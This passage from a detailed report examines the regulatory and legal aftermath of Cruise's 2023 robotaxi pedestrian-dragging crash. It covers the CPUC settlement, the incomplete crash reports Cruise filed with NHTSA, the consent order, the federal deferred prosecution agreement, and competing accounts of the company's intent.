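- its answers to the DMV's questions about getting its permits back, when it sent them to the DMV.

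These terms would have given the CPUC a written account of the October crash, but not necessarily a complete one. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, so the CPUC's copies would have had the same omission. A narrative on the DMV's form would have depended on what Cruise chose to write.

San Francisco's transport agency opposed the settlement on 29 February, arguing that complete video and audio are usually the best evidence of what happened in a driverless crash and the best check on what a company says about it. It wanted the settlement to set standards for providing recordings to the CPUC. It also objected that the terms did not address public access to the new reports.

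The agency's broader complaint was that the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports were not an accurate or complete account of the crash and its aftermath. It said the CPUC should not rely solely on reports that Cruise had commissioned, and it rejected Quinn Emanuel's use of Cruise's meeting with city officials as evidence of good faith. It asked the CPUC either to gather more information and revise the settlement or to hold the original evidentiary hearing. It said any settlement should acknowledge what had happened and address whether Cruise had broken the rules.

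SFist described this as a request for an independent investigation. The city's filing did not use that phrase, but the description is fair because the city wanted the CPUC to develop its own view of the facts. Cruise replied on 6 March, and SFist reported that the CPUC declined to investigate and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report. As a result, nobody cross-examined Kong and Alvarado about the phone call. A hearing would have put Alvarado's account under oath, as Kong's already was, though it might not have settled whose memory was right.

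### After the settlement

The CPUC said that Cruise's permit to carry passengers would remain suspended despite the penalty, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would close the robotaxi business, and by January Cruise had stopped operating on public roads, as Claims Journal's *US Closes Safety Investigation of GM's Cruise Robotaxi Unit* (2025) reported. The closure left little time for the promised reports to be useful.

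By then, on 7 November, the CPUC had adopted similar requirements for the whole industry (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). Every company carrying passengers in autonomous vehicles, whatever its permit, must report any collision to the CPUC and NHTSA simultaneously within one day, and must also report when its cars get stuck. The CPUC had begun this work in May 2023, before the crash, so the rules were not simply a response to Cruise. The DMV's new rules followed in April 2026.

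## The NHTSA consent order and the federal deferred prosecution agreement

Both federal penalties concern the written crash reports that Cruise had to file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. Cruise filed three reports. The first two left out the dragging, and the third disclosed it a month after the crash. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise released, gives the fullest account of how they were written and reproduces many of the staff's messages.

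### Three written reports

Cruise had handed most of this work to a paralegal. At 11:30 a.m. on 3 October, as the DMV briefing was starting, he posted a draft of the 1-day report on Slack for his supervisor, a managing counsel, and for the deputy general counsel and a communications director, whose approval Cruise's policy required. The changes were small. In the edited draft, the Nissan was "deflecting" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car instead of "launching" her there, she had first passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane, and a line about the car being undamaged was gone. Nobody discussed whether to mention that the car had dragged her.

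The paralegal said he did not know about it at the time. The two lawyers knew that the car had moved again. The deputy general counsel had raised the movement while preparing for that morning's call with NHTSA, and the managing counsel had told a colleague afterwards that the video cut out before the car moved again. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m., 57 minutes after Cruise had sent NHTSA the Full Video.

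Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether the 10-day report needed anything new, and he needed approval only if he thought it did. He asked three colleagues on Slack whether there were "any updates to this incident", and in particular any news of the pedestrian. An employee who dealt with the police replied, "Unfortunately no." That employee later said he had meant only the pedestrian's medical condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. He checked Cruise's incident database and saw nothing new. Four days after *Forbes* published the dragging story, he filed a report that stated there were "no updates" and repeated the first narrative. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that any lawyer read the report before he sent it.

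On 13 October, NHTSA held a call with Cruise to discuss the defect investigation it was about to open. Some Cruise staff on the call recalled an official saying that the agency had learned of the dragging only from the video. One employee's notes record the official's concern "that you didn't stay stopped". Although the Standing General Order called for prompt correction of mistakes, Cruise took another three weeks to correct this one, and only after General Motors intervened.

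Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, had not reviewed either of the first two reports. After speaking to General Motors, he requested a copy of the first and asked whether any later report mentioned the second movement. An employee told him that an update was due on 15 November and that the team had "not discussed" adding the movement to it, "but we certainly can". Bleich wanted it added and the report filed early. On 1 November the managing counsel objected that Cruise was about to describe the dragging in its recall filing anyway. General Motors pressed again and Bleich insisted. In the report it filed on 3 November, Cruise said the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

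Cruise had publicly acknowledged the dragging ten days before that filing, so the managing counsel was hardly trying to keep it secret by then. His objection suggests he did see these reports as a formality.

### The narrow reading of the duty

Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that the narrative needed to cover only the collision, not what the car did afterwards. In late October, Cruise's staff were preparing for a company-wide meeting, and an employee had submitted a question asking why the written report left out the pullover, writing that it "must have been an intentional decision". The managing counsel drafted an answer saying that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, that the report followed Cruise's "usual practice", and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. The deputy general counsel replied that the answer looked good to her. Bleich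 did not use it and asked staff to wait for Quinn Emanuel's review.

The answer was wrong about the video, as the managing counsel's message of 3 October shows. It was also wrong about what Cruise had to report, since NHTSA explicitly asked for post-crash details in its instructions. Cruise's staff hadn't followed the narrow reading consistently either. Their narrative described the woman's path across the road and the Nissan hitting her, both of which came before the Cruise car hit her. If the reports were meant only to announce a crash, NHTSA would have had little reason to demand updates. Quinn Emanuel thought the dragging belonged in the report, and so did the employee who had set up Cruise's system for reporting to NHTSA, who was on holiday when the crash occurred.

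### The consent order

NHTSA officials signed the settlement on 26 September 2024, and the agency announced it four days later, as Fortune (2024) reported. In the *Consent Order*, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the 1-day and 10-day reports and had left "material information" out of both. The order presents the omissions as fact, but Cruise neither admits nor disputes that the omissions broke the rules. NHTSA did not allege that anyone meant to deceive it, and did not need to, because the penalty provision, as the order describes it, applies to anyone who violates the Standing General Order.

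In the order, Cruise claimed good faith only for its review of all its other past reports. Cruise found four that needed more detail about the crash and the driving system's part in it, and amended them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without a death or severe injury.

Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, far below the Standing General Order's ceiling of about $131.6 million. Reaching that ceiling would take 5,000 violations at the daily limit of $26,315, and Cruise had two deficient reports that stood uncorrected for a month or less. If each report counts as one violation for every day until 3 November, the maximum penalty is between $1.42 million and $1.5 million, depending on which dates one includes, which is roughly what Cruise agreed to pay. NHTSA gave no calculation in the order, so the match may be a coincidence. The agency could also have argued for a higher count, for instance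 by including the four amended reports.

The other terms went well beyond crash reports. Within 60 days Cruise had to submit a corrective action plan covering its procedures, training and practices for reporting crashes. The plan had to promote "objective reporting" by making sure that narratives described what the driving system had done. Cruise also had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on:

- how many cars it had operated, how far and in what mode, broken down by zip code;
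- each software update likely to affect how the cars drove;
- traffic violations by cars driving themselves, including those that Cruise had observed but the police had not cited;
- the measures it used to judge safety, with the benchmarks it had to meet before expanding and those that would make it cut back.

Cruise and NHTSA were also to meet every 90 days, with General Motors attending, and NHTSA could shorten either interval to 60 days. The order would last two years, and NHTSA could extend it by up to one more year.

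These terms are for a company that expects to grow, as Cruise did at the time. It had resumed development work on California roads and was testing with safety drivers in Texas and Arizona, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Gets More Oversight After Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). Steve Kenner, Cruise's chief safety officer, called the agreement "a step forward in a new chapter".

In return, NHTSA would release Cruise from civil penalties over every Standing General Order report it had filed so far, once Cruise had paid and the order had expired. The release did not cover the open defect investigation or any claim by another part of the government.

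### The criminal charge

On 14 November, seven weeks after NHTSA signed the consent order, the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that it had filed a criminal information, a charge brought without a grand jury indictment. It accused Cruise of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation of the crash. The announcement gives no statute number, but its wording closely follows section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to falsify a record with that intent in any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

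Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. Most of the facts in the prosecutors' summary of the agreement were already known: the incomplete briefing, a 1-day report that the omission made "inaccurate and incomplete", and Cruise's failure to correct it in the next report. The summary does not identify who had the criminal intent or describe any message or conversation in which someone expressed it.

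The agreement required Cruise to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it to prosecutors every year. If Cruise failed to meet these terms within three years, prosecutors could take the original charge to court. Cruise had paid the fine by 26 November, according to *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* (Lee, 2024).

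The deferred prosecution agreement was a mild outcome by that year's standards. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), a law firm's survey of federal criminal settlements with companies, lists 75 guilty pleas and 14 deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors attributed their leniency mainly to Cruise's cooperation. The company had promptly told them about its internal investigation, although only after learning that they had opened their own. It had published the findings, pointed out facts likely to interest them, provided witnesses and handed over some legally privileged documents. It had also made sure the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

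The announcement names Cruise as the only defendant. An official from the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, which investigated the case with the FBI, said the agreement held "Cruise, LLC and its employees accountable". The employees lost their jobs, but prosecutors announced no charges against any of them.

### Two accounts of intent

Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. The November admission would have looked like a complete reversal to anyone who had read only the coverage that overstated this finding.

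The law firm's finding and the criminal charge differ partly because they concern different communications. Cruise itself described the finding as one about the oral briefings of 3 October, and there is fairly good evidence that Cruise tried to show NHTSA the whole video then. The charge was about a written report. The two are compatible, since a team could honestly try to play the video in the morning and still file a false report that afternoon.

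The charge also covers an intent to "influence" an investigation, which is easier to establish than an intent to hide the dragging. Someone who left details out of the narrative so that NHTSA would attribute the crash to the Nissan might have that intent even while knowing that the agency already had the recording.

The prosecutors also had more evidence than Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed no regulators and could not interview some employees and contractors. The prosecutors could question NHTSA's staff, had federal agents working on the case, and received information from Cruise that they said they could not otherwise have obtained. The announcement does not show whether any of this was direct evidence of intent.

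Federal courts generally hold a company responsible for a crime by an employee who was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, a principle the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). One employee's intent can be enough, even if the company's leaders knew nothing. This principle explains at most part of the gap, because Quinn Emanuel's finding covered employees as well as leaders. Some courts have also allowed prosecutors to combine what several employees knew, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). That would make up for the paralegal's ignorance, since the lawyers reviewing his draft knew what he did not. But prosecutors would normally still need to show that somebody left out the dragging in order to influence NHTSA, not just that somebody knew about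 it.

They never had to show it, because Cruise settled. A trial could have gone on for years while the company was trying to win back its permits, and its own lawyers would have been obvious witnesses. The $500,000 fine was trivial by comparison. General Motors later estimated that leaving the robotaxi business would save it about $1 billion a year, according to Fortune (2025), and at that rate the fine equals less than five hours' spending. A company in that position might accept a charge even if it thought it could win at trial.

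Quinn Emanuel's account has the opposite bias, since Cruise was paying for it. The firm blamed the problems with the written reports on Cruise's decision to leave them to a paralegal and on lawyers who "provided little oversight". That explanation fits the 10-day report well but the 1-day report much less well, because two lawyers who knew about the movement had the draft in front of them while the wording was being adjusted. The innocent explanation is that the lawyers were following a bad habit. The four other reports that Cruise had to amend give this some support, as does the fact that NHTSA had the recording before the report arrived.

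Cruise's admission is better evidence about the 1-day report than the law firm's finding, because it addresses that report directly and followed a longer inquiry with better access. No court has tested the admission, and although it is good evidence that prosecutors had a case worth settling, it is much weaker evidence that any particular person set out to deceive NHTSA.

### After the robotaxis stopped

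Less than a month after the criminal settlement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. In its annual report for 2025, General Motors describes winding down the service and combining the work of Cruise's engineers with its own. It aims to build on Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, and eventually to make fully autonomous cars for private owners. The company wrote off $142 million of Cruise's technology and intellectual property in 2024.

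Most of the promised reports therefore had little left to cover. The corrective action plan was due on 25 November 2024, before the announcement, but the first of the 90-day reports on software, traffic violations and safety benchmarks was not due until 25 December. Closing the business did not by itself end the consent order, which also binds Cruise's parents and successors. The order's two-year term ended on 26 September 2026 unless NHTSA extended it. The deferred prosecution agreement runs until November 2027 unless the parties have ended it early.

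NHTSA closed its defect investigation in January 2025 without deciding whether Cruise's cars had been careful enough around pedestrians. The evidence would have been an awkward basis for a ruling, because Cruise had selected the 2,759 reports that investigators analysed and had itself judged that 1,113 of them involved a conflict with a pedestrian. NHTSA reserved the right to act again if circumstances changed.

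The Securities and Exchange Commission's inquiry, which Cruise disclosed in January 2024, has no publicly known outcome. General Motors does not list it among the material legal proceedings in its 2025 annual report. The inquiry may be over, or the company may just not expect a material loss from it.

An amendment to NHTSA's Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. More time would have given the paralegal a better chance of hearing about the dragging, but the two lawyers who reviewed his first draft already knew that the car had moved again.
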